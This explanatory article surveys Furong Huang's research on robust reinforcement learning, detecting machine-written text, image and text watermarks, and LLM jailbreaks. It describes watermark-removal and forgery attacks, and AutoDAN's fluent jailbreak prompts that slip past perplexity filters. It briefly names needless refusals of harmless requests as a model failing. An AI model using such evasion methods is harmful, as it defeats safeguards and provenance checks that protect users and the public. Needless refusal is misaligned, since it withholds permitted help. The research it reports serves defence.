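# Furong Huang's work on trustworthy machine learning, jailbreaks and watermark robustness

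## Learning theory and robust decision-making, 2010 to 2024

Furong Huang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. She works on trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make learned systems robust, fair, interpretable and safe as well as accurate. Her group first studied the mathematics of learning, then agents that make long sequences of decisions. Since 2023 it has worked largely on language models and AI-generated content. Students or outside collaborators led most of the papers.

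Huang came to the United States from China in 2010 with a background in electrical engineering and wireless communication. In a University of Maryland interview, *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she recalls that she had never heard of machine learning when her adviser suggested a course in it at the University of California, Irvine. She received her doctorate there in 2016 and spent a year at Microsoft Research in New York, according to her ICLR biography, *Furong Huang*. She then joined Maryland, where her interests now extend to robots and to models that predict the consequences of actions.

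An adversarial attack deliberately changes a system's input to make the system fail, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Its actions earn a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. A language model reads and writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless or unmarked items that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 percent, a detector of machine-written essays would wrongly flag ten of every thousand essays that students wrote themselves. Alignment means making a system's behaviour match what people intend and value.

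### Early theory

Huang's early research dealt with hidden structure in data. A collection of news articles reflects a handful of topics, for example, but the data contain only words. Statistics on how words occur together fill a table with several dimensions, called a tensor. Tensor decomposition splits this table into simple pieces, one for each hidden component. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) treated the four-dimensional case, $T=\sum_i a_i\otimes a_i\otimes a_i\otimes a_i$, where the vectors $a_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. This decomposition is unique apart from the order and sign of the vectors, so the method recovers the components themselves. Factorising an ordinary two-dimensional table does not guarantee this, because many different pairs of factors multiply to the same table.

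The components are hard to find. Any reordering of a correct answer is also correct, and this symmetry creates many saddle points, where the surface is level but falls away in some direction. Gradient descent, the standard training method, follows the slope downhill and can stall where the slope is zero. Ge and colleagues added random noise to each step. On the surface $x^2-y^2$, which has a saddle at the origin, a step size of 0.1 multiplies any displacement in $y$ by 1.2, so a random nudge of 0.001 grows to about 1 within 38 steps. The team proved that noisy descent very probably arrives near a local minimum in a manageable (polynomial) number of steps. The proof requires a smooth, bounded function on which every saddle curves definitely downward in at least one direction. A 2022 award profile, Innovators Under 35's *Furong HUANG*, describes the result as convergence to "optimal solutions",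 which overstates it, since a local minimum need not be the best one. For tensor decomposition this distinction doesn't matter, because the team designed an objective whose every local minimum is a valid answer.

### Agents under attack

The papers on reinforcement learning share one basic setting. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. An adversary gives the agent an altered version $\tilde{s}$, and the agent acts on that. The true state doesn't change, so a car with a falsified GPS reading is still in the same place. A budget $\epsilon$ limits the alteration, usually so that no number in the observation changes by more than $\epsilon$. The attack happens after training, when the policy is fixed.

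Small errors add up in this setting because each action affects the situation for the next one. For example, a walking robot might earn one point for every step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps. If slight sensor noise gives it a 0.5 percent chance of falling at each step, it still gets 99.5 percent of its decisions right. But its chance of finishing the run is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7 percent, and its average score falls from 1,000 to roughly 200.

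The damage also depends heavily on which reading is wrong. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error of 0.4 to one sensor at a time on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An error in the torso's rotation speed cut the average score from 3,548 to 415, while the same error in the torso's angle did not lower it. They therefore argue against using a single fixed budget for every sensor, as most of the work described here does.

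An adversary can do more damage by planning ahead. Many earlier attacks only pushed the agent away from its best action at each moment. A planning adversary may allow a good action if it leads the agent to a worse outcome later. Finding the strongest adversary is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the agent's loss. Solving it directly becomes impractical when the observations are images, because the adversary must choose a value for every pixel.

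Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divided the task between a learned "director" and an optimiser called the "actor". The director chooses the direction in which to push the agent's behaviour, and the actor computes the alteration that pushes it furthest that way within the budget. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's problem is far smaller than one that covers every pixel. The team proved that an optimal director, paired with the actor, produces the strongest attack the budget allows.

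In the game Pong, this attack reduced the agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, while random noise of the same size had no effect. The alteration was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. A screen could not display such a small change, so a real attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network. Agents with earlier defences also failed. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an agent trained against the previous strongest attack still scored 3,765 under that attack, but only 220 under the new one. The new attack requires knowledge of the agent's policy, and it was not more damaging in every test. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it reduced an undefended agent's score to −356, while the older attack reduced it to −660.

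### Training against the worst case

One defence is to alternate between training the agent and training an attacker. Sun and colleagues also trained an agent this way, and it still scored 2,986 points on Ant under the new attack. But the attacker needs its own practice runs, which greatly increases the amount of training needed. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), which trains the agent without an attacker.

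The method first estimates which actions an attacker could provoke. For a given state, it computes upper and lower bounds on the policy's output across all observations within the attacker's budget. If a robot would normally apply a force of 0.3 to a joint, the bounds might be 0.1 and 0.5. The bounds are conservative, so the range can include actions that no permitted attack would produce.

An additional network, the worst-attack critic, then estimates how much reward the agent would collect if the attacker always provoked the most damaging action in that range. It learns from a modified Bellman equation, the standard rule that values an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

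$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, $s'$ is the next state and $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions an attacker could make the agent take there. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and in the next state the usual action has a value of 100 while the worst action in the set has a value of 40. The ordinary estimate is then 100, and the worst-case estimate is 40.6. The minimum also applies at every later step, so the worst-case estimate reflects a whole run under attack. The critic learns from the agent's existing runs, so it needs no extra ones.

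The policy trains on an adjustable weighting of the ordinary and worst-case estimates. This favours a route well away from a hazard over a closer one that is safe only while the sensors are accurate. A further term penalises the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. This penalty counts most in critical states, where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. The budget also grows gradually during training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes why such pacing is difficult: too strong an attack can make the task unsolvable and leave nothing to learn from, while too weak an attack produces little robustness.

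Liang and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games and on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table gives average MuJoCo scores over 50 runs, with no attack and under the director-and-actor attack. PPO is a standard training algorithm with no defence, and PA-ATLA-PPO is the alternating defence from 2021.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | PA-ATLA-PPO, no attack | PA-ATLA-PPO, attacked | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, attacked |
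|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 160 | 3,449 | 2,521 | 3,616 | 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 804 | 4,178 | 2,248 | 4,156 | 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −356 | 6,289 | 3,840 | 6,032 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −2,580 | 5,469 | 2,986 | 5,596 | 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO is moderately more robust than alternating training. On Hopper the gain is smaller than the variation between runs, although WocaR-PPO did clearly better under an older attack, scoring 2,390 against 1,529. The reduction in training time and steps is more substantial. WocaR-PPO needed 2.3 hours and 2 million steps on Hopper, against 5.2 hours and 5 million for the alternating defence. On Ant it needed 8.7 hours and 7.5 million steps, against 12.3 hours and 10 million.

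Protection was much weaker in some of the Atari games. In RoadRunner, the WocaR agent scored 44,156 without an attack and 8,239 under the strongest one, a loss of about four-fifths. An undefended agent kept only 203 points.

### Teams that receive false messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) studies teams of agents that exchange messages, such as drones that share observations by radio. An attacker falsifies some of the messages that reach one agent. The paper limits the number of false messages rather than the size of each change, because a false message may differ completely from the true one and a size limit would miss many realistic attacks. In a team of $N$ agents, each receives $N-1$ messages, and the attacker may rewrite any $C$ of them, where $C$ is less than $(N-1)/2$.

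The defence, Ablated Message Ensemble, trains a policy to act on $k$ messages drawn at random. In use, the agent applies this policy to every possible group of $k$ messages and combines the resulting actions. It takes a majority vote when the actions are separate options, such as left or right, and the median when they lie on a scale, such as speed. For the median, the guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain only honest messages:

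$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With ten agents and $k=2$, nine messages form 36 pairs. The condition holds if two messages are false, which leaves 21 clean pairs, but fails if three are false, which leaves 15. Using smaller groups of messages allows more of them to be false but gives each decision less information.

Under voting, the winning action must receive more votes than there are groups containing a false message, which is 15 in the example with two false messages. The agent can check this at every step, given an assumed value of $C$.

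When the conditions hold, the guarantee applies whatever method the attacker uses. The action that wins a vote is one that some group of honest messages would also have produced. If this holds throughout a run, the total reward cannot fall below the worst that the policy could have earned from random groups of honest messages. The median guarantees only that each component of the action stays within the range of honest suggestions. That is usually harmless, since 45 miles per hour is safe if 40 and 50 both are. But the middle can be worse than either end, as when one group would steer left around an obstacle and another would steer right. The reward guarantee for continuous actions is therefore reduced by an amount that grows with how much such choices affect the outcome.

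The guarantee does not cover falsified sensors or an attacker who controls half or more of the messages. It also does not improve a policy that performs badly on honest messages. In a large team, checking every group would take too long, so the agent can sample some of them, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

Sun and colleagues tested nine agents gathering food and ten distributors managing stock for 300 buyers. The defence kept rewards close to their level without an attack under one or two false messages, and it still outperformed the alternatives with three. Undefended agents and agents trained against an attacker sometimes did worse than agents that could not communicate.

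Attacks on messages have since become more selective. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that earlier attacks often chose the channel at random or by a fixed rule. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) presents ways to choose which messages to alter, which agent to target and when. Better targeting cannot by itself defeat the 2022 guarantee, which already allows for the worst choice of messages at every step, but it could do more harm at steps where the guarantee's conditions fail.

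### The cost of preparing for the worst

Critics of worst-case training object that it sacrifices ordinary performance to guard against attacks that may never happen. On HalfCheetah, for example, WocaR-PPO scored 15 percent less than plain PPO without an attack, although it lost little on Ant and gained on Hopper. Liang and colleagues also found that giving worst-case reward more weight lowered ordinary reward. Other defences can reduce performance far more. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), a hardened drone controller scored 553 without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the original.

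In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), Liu, Deng and colleagues in Huang's group argue that real attackers rarely reach the worst case, because they must first get past protected sensors and the optimal attack is hard to learn. Their system, PROTECTED, keeps several policies and switches between them based on results to keep regret low. Regret is the reward lost over all runs compared with the best single policy in hindsight. They proved that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against every attacker when it must compete with all possible policies, so PROTECTED uses a small set.

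Training builds this set one policy at a time. A new policy is useful only if no weighted mixture of the existing ones does at least as well against every attacker. Once deployed, the agent draws a policy at random at the start of each run, observes the total reward, and gives more weight to policies that have done well.

With five policies, PROTECTED scored 6,319 on Walker2d without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest one, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR-PPO. On Ant, the score under attack rose from 3,164 with WocaR-PPO to 4,312 with PROTECTED. The improvement on Hopper was small relative to the variation between runs, and on HalfCheetah WocaR-PPO still did better against one of the older attacks. For the simulated robots, these results are a fairly good answer to the objection, since performance improved both with and without attacks.

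However, the adaptation takes time. In tests against unknown fixed attackers, the best policy emerged within 800 runs, which is little help if a single failure would destroy the machine. Training also took about twice as long as for the group's earlier defences. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which a near-optimal set needs at least $2^H$ policies for a run of $H$ steps, or more than a million for 20 steps. In their experiments, three policies were enough to beat the earlier defences, so the number needed in practice depends on the task.

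Liang, Huang and others also developed GRAD, a game-theoretic defence that treats the agent and the attacker as opponents and accounts for attacks in which each alteration depends on the previous step. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues, a separate group at Tulane and Fudan universities, consider both GRAD and PROTECTED computationally demanding and unable to scale to agents that work from images.

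### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

The same Tulane and Fudan study challenges this line of defence more broadly. Instead of adding faint noise, its attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic but false scene. A driving agent might be shown a street with the pedestrians removed, for example. Sun and colleagues report that the attack breaks known defences and cuts rewards by more than half. WocaR-RL's worst-case estimate covers only changes within a small numerical limit, which removing pedestrians from a scene would far exceed. The 2022 WocaR-RL paper had already named other kinds of attack as an open problem.

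WocaR-RL has become a standard point of comparison for defences against small changes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests a newer method, CAR-PPO, against it on the same four robots, and Chen and colleagues still included it in their experiments in November 2026. Research on formal guarantees also continues, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026). *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, finds that defences often depend on the environment and can lose much of their performance outside it, and that none works universally.

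### Single predictions

Huang's group also worked on systems that make one prediction at a time. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tracked how an image classifier's boundary between classes moves during training and gave priority to the examples closest to it. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Che and colleagues (2022) sought to keep a model fair across demographic groups when the data it is used on differ from its training data. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) improved image classification with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by first inferring context such as the background and then using it to identify the object.

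## Detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, from 2023

In spring 2023, two groups in Maryland's computer science department reached opposite conclusions about whether anyone can reliably tell machine-written text from human writing. Soheil Feizi's group posted its paper on 17 March, and Huang's group replied on 10 April. They used the same mathematics and disagreed mainly about how much text a detector is likely to have.

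### The 2023 disagreement over detection

Both papers treat human writing and a model's output as probability distributions, $h$ and $m$, over all possible texts. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m,h)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_s |m(s)-h(s)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. Suppose only three sentences existed, and people wrote them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time while a model wrote them 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time. The differences would add up to 0.2, and the distance would be half of that, or 0.1.

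A detector scores each text and flags those above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more machine text. The usual summary across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling for every detector:

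$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}(m,h)-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(m,h)^2}{2}$$

The proof uses the fact that, at any threshold, the share of machine texts caught exceeds the false positive rate by at most the distance. At a distance of 0.5 the ceiling is 0.875, and at 0.2 it is 0.68. A plagiarism checker can catch 90 percent of machine essays while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones only if the distance is at least 0.89.

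The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires that better models come closer to human writing, which is much harder to establish. Sadasivan and colleagues compared text from the web with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the estimated distance fell as the model grew. To make the estimate possible, they merged the vocabulary into five groups of tokens. Merging can only hide differences, so the true distances are at least as large and need not follow the same trend. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, which is a different goal from writing as people do, though an adversary could still train a model to imitate people.

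Sadasivan and colleagues also attacked working detectors, including those that look for watermarks, which are hidden signals placed in generated content so that its origin can be checked later. Repeated automatic paraphrasing cut the detection rate for watermarked passages of about 300 tokens from 99.3 to 9.7 percent, at a 1 percent false positive rate. Human raters judged that about 70 percent of the paraphrases preserved the content well. The group also forged a watermark in text the model had not written, which could damage the reputation of the model's developer.

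Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the ceiling for a single text but considered a detector that sees $n$ texts from the same source. Small differences then accumulate, and the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. If $\delta$ is the distance for one text and $\epsilon$ the target AUROC, they give the number of samples needed as

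$$n=\Omega\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means that the number grows at least this fast, up to a constant.

For example, suppose people use a certain word in 50 percent of their sentences, a model uses it in 60 percent, and nothing else differs. The distance is 0.1, and one sentence gives almost no evidence of who wrote it. In 100 sentences, the word appears about 50 times in human text and 60 times in machine text, give or take 5, and counting it gives an AUROC of about 0.92. Halving the distance quadruples the text required, so the same reliability takes 400 sentences if the model's rate is 55 percent, and 10,000 if it is 51 percent.

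Some differences are easier to detect than the formula implies. If a model used a phrase in one sentence in ten and people never used it, the distance would also be 0.1, but a sample of 30 of the model's sentences would contain the phrase about 96 percent of the time.

### How far the reply holds

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. Sentences in a document usually aren't, because they share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to text that covers several topics, where sentences on the same topic are linked. The number of samples needed then also increases with the number of sentences per topic and how strongly they are linked. A hundred sentences on one subject can therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred on different subjects.

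The samples must also come from one source. If a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest, the word in the example appears in 55 percent of sentences instead of 60. This halves the distance, so the detector needs 400 sentences instead of 100. Sadasivan and colleagues made both objections in a later version of their paper. They wrote that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several essays on one assignment, and that a person may edit what a bot posts.

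The best possible detector in the reply compares a text's exact probability under the human and AI distributions. Nobody knows these probabilities for human writing, so practical detectors do worse. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tested real detectors on news articles and Wikipedia passages. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73 to 97 percent when it was given two independent passages instead of one. Ready-made detectors' scores rose from around 50 to 90 percent as the text got longer. The estimate for an ideal detector rose from 58 to 97 percent when it compared six-word sequences instead of single words. The last figure may be too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in 500 passages, so even two sets of human writing would look different by that measure.

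Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15 percent in these tests, far less than in the Feizi group's experiment. But Chakraborty and colleagues used a small paraphrasing model that Feizi's group had treated as the weak option, and they tested a different kind of detector.

In their 2023 survey of the field, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Huang and her coauthors compare the two results and call the negative one pessimistic because it ignores the amount of text. This is a good objection for a social media account with thousands of posts, but the limit on detection still applies to a single short essay, so Feizi's caution is more appropriate there.

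Huang gave her own view the same year in *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, a University of Maryland article on the dispute. She expected "a constant arms race" between generators and detectors and hoped that it would improve both. She argued that one mistake by a detector was no reason to give up on detection, and wanted an active effort to protect the public, particularly minorities who already face bias. She also called for stakeholders to talk to policymakers "about setting ground rules through regulation" and for oversight of how language models progress.

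Feizi agreed that detectors need not be perfect, only harder to beat, and opposed banning tools such as ChatGPT. The two differed more over what a detector's result could justify. A platform that screens many accounts and can recheck them can reasonably tolerate single errors, but one error can be enough to wrongly accuse a student over an essay. Feizi warned that such accusations are often impossible to dispute.

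### Stress-testing image watermarks

A watermark avoids part of this problem because the provider deliberately makes its output different from human work, but someone may try to remove the watermark. Earlier studies of image watermarks used different attacks, quality measures and error rates, so their results were hard to compare. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduced a common test.

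WAVES applies 26 attacks to images from three datasets: DiffusionDB, MS-COCO and a set generated by OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The attacks fall into three categories. Distortions are ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, regeneration uses another generative model to redraw the image, and adversarial attacks add faint, calculated changes. Because erasing a watermark is of little use to an attacker if it ruins the image, the team also measured damage to the image with eight metrics, which they combined into one score.

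The team measured how many watermarks a detector still found at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a detector that checks a million unmarked images raises 1,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at the 1 percent rate common in earlier work. If the collection also holds 10,000 watermarked images and the detector finds 95 percent of them, about one flag in ten is wrong at the stricter rate and just over half at the looser one. AUROC can hide this difference because it averages over thresholds that no one would use.

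The three watermarks in the main comparison put their signals in different places:

- Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts to build an image. To check for it, the detector runs the process backwards and estimates that noise.
- Stable Signature alters the generator's decoder, the part that turns a compressed internal representation into pixels, so that every image it produces carries the mark.
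- StegaStamp uses a separate neural network to add a signal to the finished image. Its designers meant it to survive in the physical world, and trained it on distortions that imitate real conditions.

The table shows the average share of watermarks still detected in each category. The averages weight every attack in the WAVES results equally, although some attacks did much more visible damage than others.

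| Watermark | 12 distortions | 6 regeneration attacks | 8 adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 73% | 66% | 77% |
| Stable Signature | 73% | 12% | nearly 100% |
| StegaStamp | 78% | 96% | 100% |

Stable Signature failed against regeneration because the redrawn image comes from a different decoder, which was not trained to add the watermark. Tree-Ring's results varied widely across the eight adversarial attacks. Three left fewer than half of the watermarks detectable, with little visible change to the image, while others had almost no effect. Tree-Ring's detector has to recover the original noise through the internal representation, so small disturbances there can make detection fail. StegaStamp was the most robust overall. A few distortions often defeated it, but they also degraded the image.

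The team also tested whether a watermark could identify which user had made an image. Accuracy fell as the number of possible users rose to a million, since telling many similar marks apart requires reading them more exactly.

An and colleagues concluded that companies should avoid pairing a watermark with a publicly available encoder and decoder, because attackers can study them. DALL·E 3 used a public encoder and decoder at the time. The team also suggested training watermarks against a wider range of alterations, combining methods with different weaknesses, or adding redundant bits so that a damaged message can be reconstructed. But making watermarks more robust can reduce image quality, which fell slightly when the team trained Stable Signature's extractor to withstand blur and rotation. StegaStamp can also leave visible artefacts, though the team still saw it as a possible path towards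 robust watermarks.

### The "Erasing the Invisible" competition

Huang's group and collaborators, including Feizi, then invited outsiders to attack watermarks in a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. WAVES inspired the competition, according to its website, Erasing the Invisible. Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking method the provider had used, but those in the "black-box" track did not, as the winning team explains in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025).

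Ding, An and colleagues, who organised the contest, write in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that it drew 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. Human checks confirmed the final rankings. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89 percent of the images while keeping visual quality high.

*DSC261 Final Report*, a student replication of the winning entry, lists StegaStamp and Tree-Ring as the watermarks under test. The 89 percent figure combines the two. If half of the images carried StegaStamp and the teams removed every Tree-Ring mark, they would still have had to remove 78 percent of the StegaStamp marks to reach that average. The regeneration attacks in WAVES were far less effective against StegaStamp, leaving 96 percent of its marks detectable.

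The competition therefore left little hope that the existing version of StegaStamp would resist removal. It did not refute the broader advice to train watermarks against many alterations, because it tested only existing designs. WAVES used a fixed set of attacks by people with little knowledge of the watermark, and An and colleagues had warned that better-informed attackers could do more damage. The competitors could adapt to a known target and received feedback on their attempts, which an attacker without access to the provider's detector would not have.

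Even if an attack removes the watermark from 89 percent of images, a large collection may still be detectable. If each image independently had an 11 percent chance of keeping its mark, an account that posted 20 treated images would have at least one marked image about 90 percent of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues made the same argument for text, also assuming independence. An attacker who can tell which removals failed would discard those images.

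### Text watermarks, copying and training data

Watermarks can also affect what a language model reveals about its training data. Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, studied a common type of text watermark, which uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model more likely to produce green ones. A detector uses the same rule to count the green tokens, which are more frequent in watermarked text than in ordinary writing.

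This bias makes word-for-word copying much harder. In a memorised passage, the model gives each correct next token a probability close to 1, but about half of those tokens will be red. The watermark adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its relative weight by $e^{\delta}$, or about 22,000 at $\delta=10$, the strength used in most of the experiments. If a correct next token is red and had a 99 percent probability before watermarking, and green tokens shared half of the remaining 1 percent, the correct token's probability falls to about 0.9 percent.

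These reductions multiply over a whole passage. The team measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. With one version of the watermark on Meta's Llama-30B language model, the lowest perplexity among the training passages rose to 5.1 times its original value. For a 32-token passage, this makes exact reproduction about $5.1^{32}$, or more than $10^{22}$, times less likely.

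Random changes to the scores, of the same strength as the watermark's, had almost the same effect, so the protection comes from disturbing the model's predictions, whether or not the disturbance carries a detectable signal. The protection weakens quickly as the watermark becomes weaker. As the watermark grew stronger, writing quality fell more slowly than exact copying, so a provider has some room to balance the two. Reducing exact copying does not necessarily prevent near-copies. For heavily memorised books, only a strong watermark made the model's continuation clearly less similar to the original.

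The same disturbance interferes with membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. These tests rely on signs that the model has seen the text before, such as unusually low perplexity, and a copyright holder could use them to look for unauthorised training. Across five models and five tests, watermarking lowered the AUROC by up to 16.4 percentage points, but the drop varied greatly. With Llama-13B and passages from books, the AUROC of a test that compares a text with its lower-case version fell from 77.6 to 67.2 percent, while that of a test based on the least likely tokens fell only from 70.2 to 68.5 percent. Neither test was very reliable even without watermarking.

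Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues partly restored the performance of the test based on unlikely tokens. An auditor who knows the watermark's rule and strength can approximately remove its bias by dividing the probability of each green token by $e^{\delta}$. This correction improved results in 95 percent of cases, by up to 4.8 points. However, the provider must share the details of the watermark and the probability of every token, and may have little reason to do so when facing a copyright claim. The team calls watermarking a "double-edged sword" for copyright regulators because it discourages copying in the output but makes violations in training harder to find.

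### Watermarks and the law in 2026

Large companies now mark much of what their AI systems generate. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026), describes three approaches. Google's SynthID embeds an invisible signal as the content is created. OpenAI supports C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata. Meta combines visible and invisible watermarks with C2PA labels. Metadata is stored in the file separately from the picture, so someone copying the image can lose it by accident.

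Cao and colleagues cite nine independent studies that found vulnerabilities in current watermarking, and conclude that many methods withstand basic distortions but fail against more sophisticated attackers. They are as worried about forgery as about removal, because someone who copies a valid watermark onto a harmful image can make it appear to come from a trusted provider. These findings cover watermarking methods in general and do not give a failure rate for SynthID or any other commercial system.

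In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that watermarking can prevent misuse only if every major generator uses it, since an adversary could otherwise choose one that does not. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers across the market to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. A July amendment postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but kept the August date for transparency, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

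People and organisations that use these systems have duties too, and must clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission published the voluntary code on 10 June to help companies comply. One part covers marking by providers and the other covers visible labels, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). China also requires watermarks on AI-generated content, while Cao and colleagues report that the United States has combined executive orders and federal guidelines with voluntary industry standards.

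## Testing language models for jailbreaks, needless refusals and poisoned data, from 2023

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, but a prompt called a jailbreak can get a model to answer them anyway. Models also make needless refusals, turning down harmless requests that sound dangerous. Huang's group has studied both problems since 2023, along with attacks on a model's training data and on the model itself.

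### Jailbreaks and perplexity filters

In 2023, people wrote some jailbreaks by hand, usually in readable prose, and providers could block these once they circulated online. Programs generated others in almost unlimited numbers, but these looked like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain and colleagues, therefore proposed rejecting prompts that do not look like normal language.

Such a filter uses a language model to measure the perplexity of a prompt. For a text of $n$ tokens,

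$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 12, the perplexity would be 12. The filter flags any prompt above a chosen threshold. As with detectors of machine-written text, a stricter (here lower) threshold catches more but also raises more false alarms, for example over harmless prompts with many typing errors.

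In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that automatically generated attack prompts can be fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Sicheng Zhu of the University of Maryland led the work during an internship at Adobe Research. Xiaogeng Liu and coauthors used the name AutoDAN for a different attack in another 2023 paper, *Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*. Their attack uses a genetic algorithm, while Zhu's uses gradients.

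To set a realistic threshold, Zhu and colleagues collected more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts and chose the perplexity that flagged 10 percent of them, which was 884. The median prompt scored 126. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, the text added by the best-known earlier attack averaged 287,884, while AutoDAN's averaged 12, making it more predictable than most real users' prompts.

On Vicuna-7B, the filter cut the success rate of the gibberish attack from 96 percent to zero. With the filter on, AutoDAN succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the best earlier method, a version of the gibberish attack adjusted for readability. The gap was smaller on two other open models, at 89 versus 70 percent on Guanaco-7B and 96 versus 79 percent on Pythia-12B. But Pythia-12B answered 84 percent of the harmful requests even without an attack.

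A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the filter would have had to flag more than 90 percent of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60 percent. Perplexity measures how natural a prompt reads, not what the user is requesting. The filter still protects against gibberish and takes little compute, but a provider needs other defences too.

The success rates come from a simple automatic check, which counted an attack as successful unless the response began with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because a model can also refuse in other words or give a useless answer, Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand. They found that the check overestimated success by 10 percent on Vicuna-7B, 15 percent on GPT-3.5 and 9 percent on GPT-4. AutoDAN's true rate on Vicuna was probably nearer 80 percent than 88, but that error is too small to explain the difference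 between 88 and 21 percent.

### Refusing harmless requests

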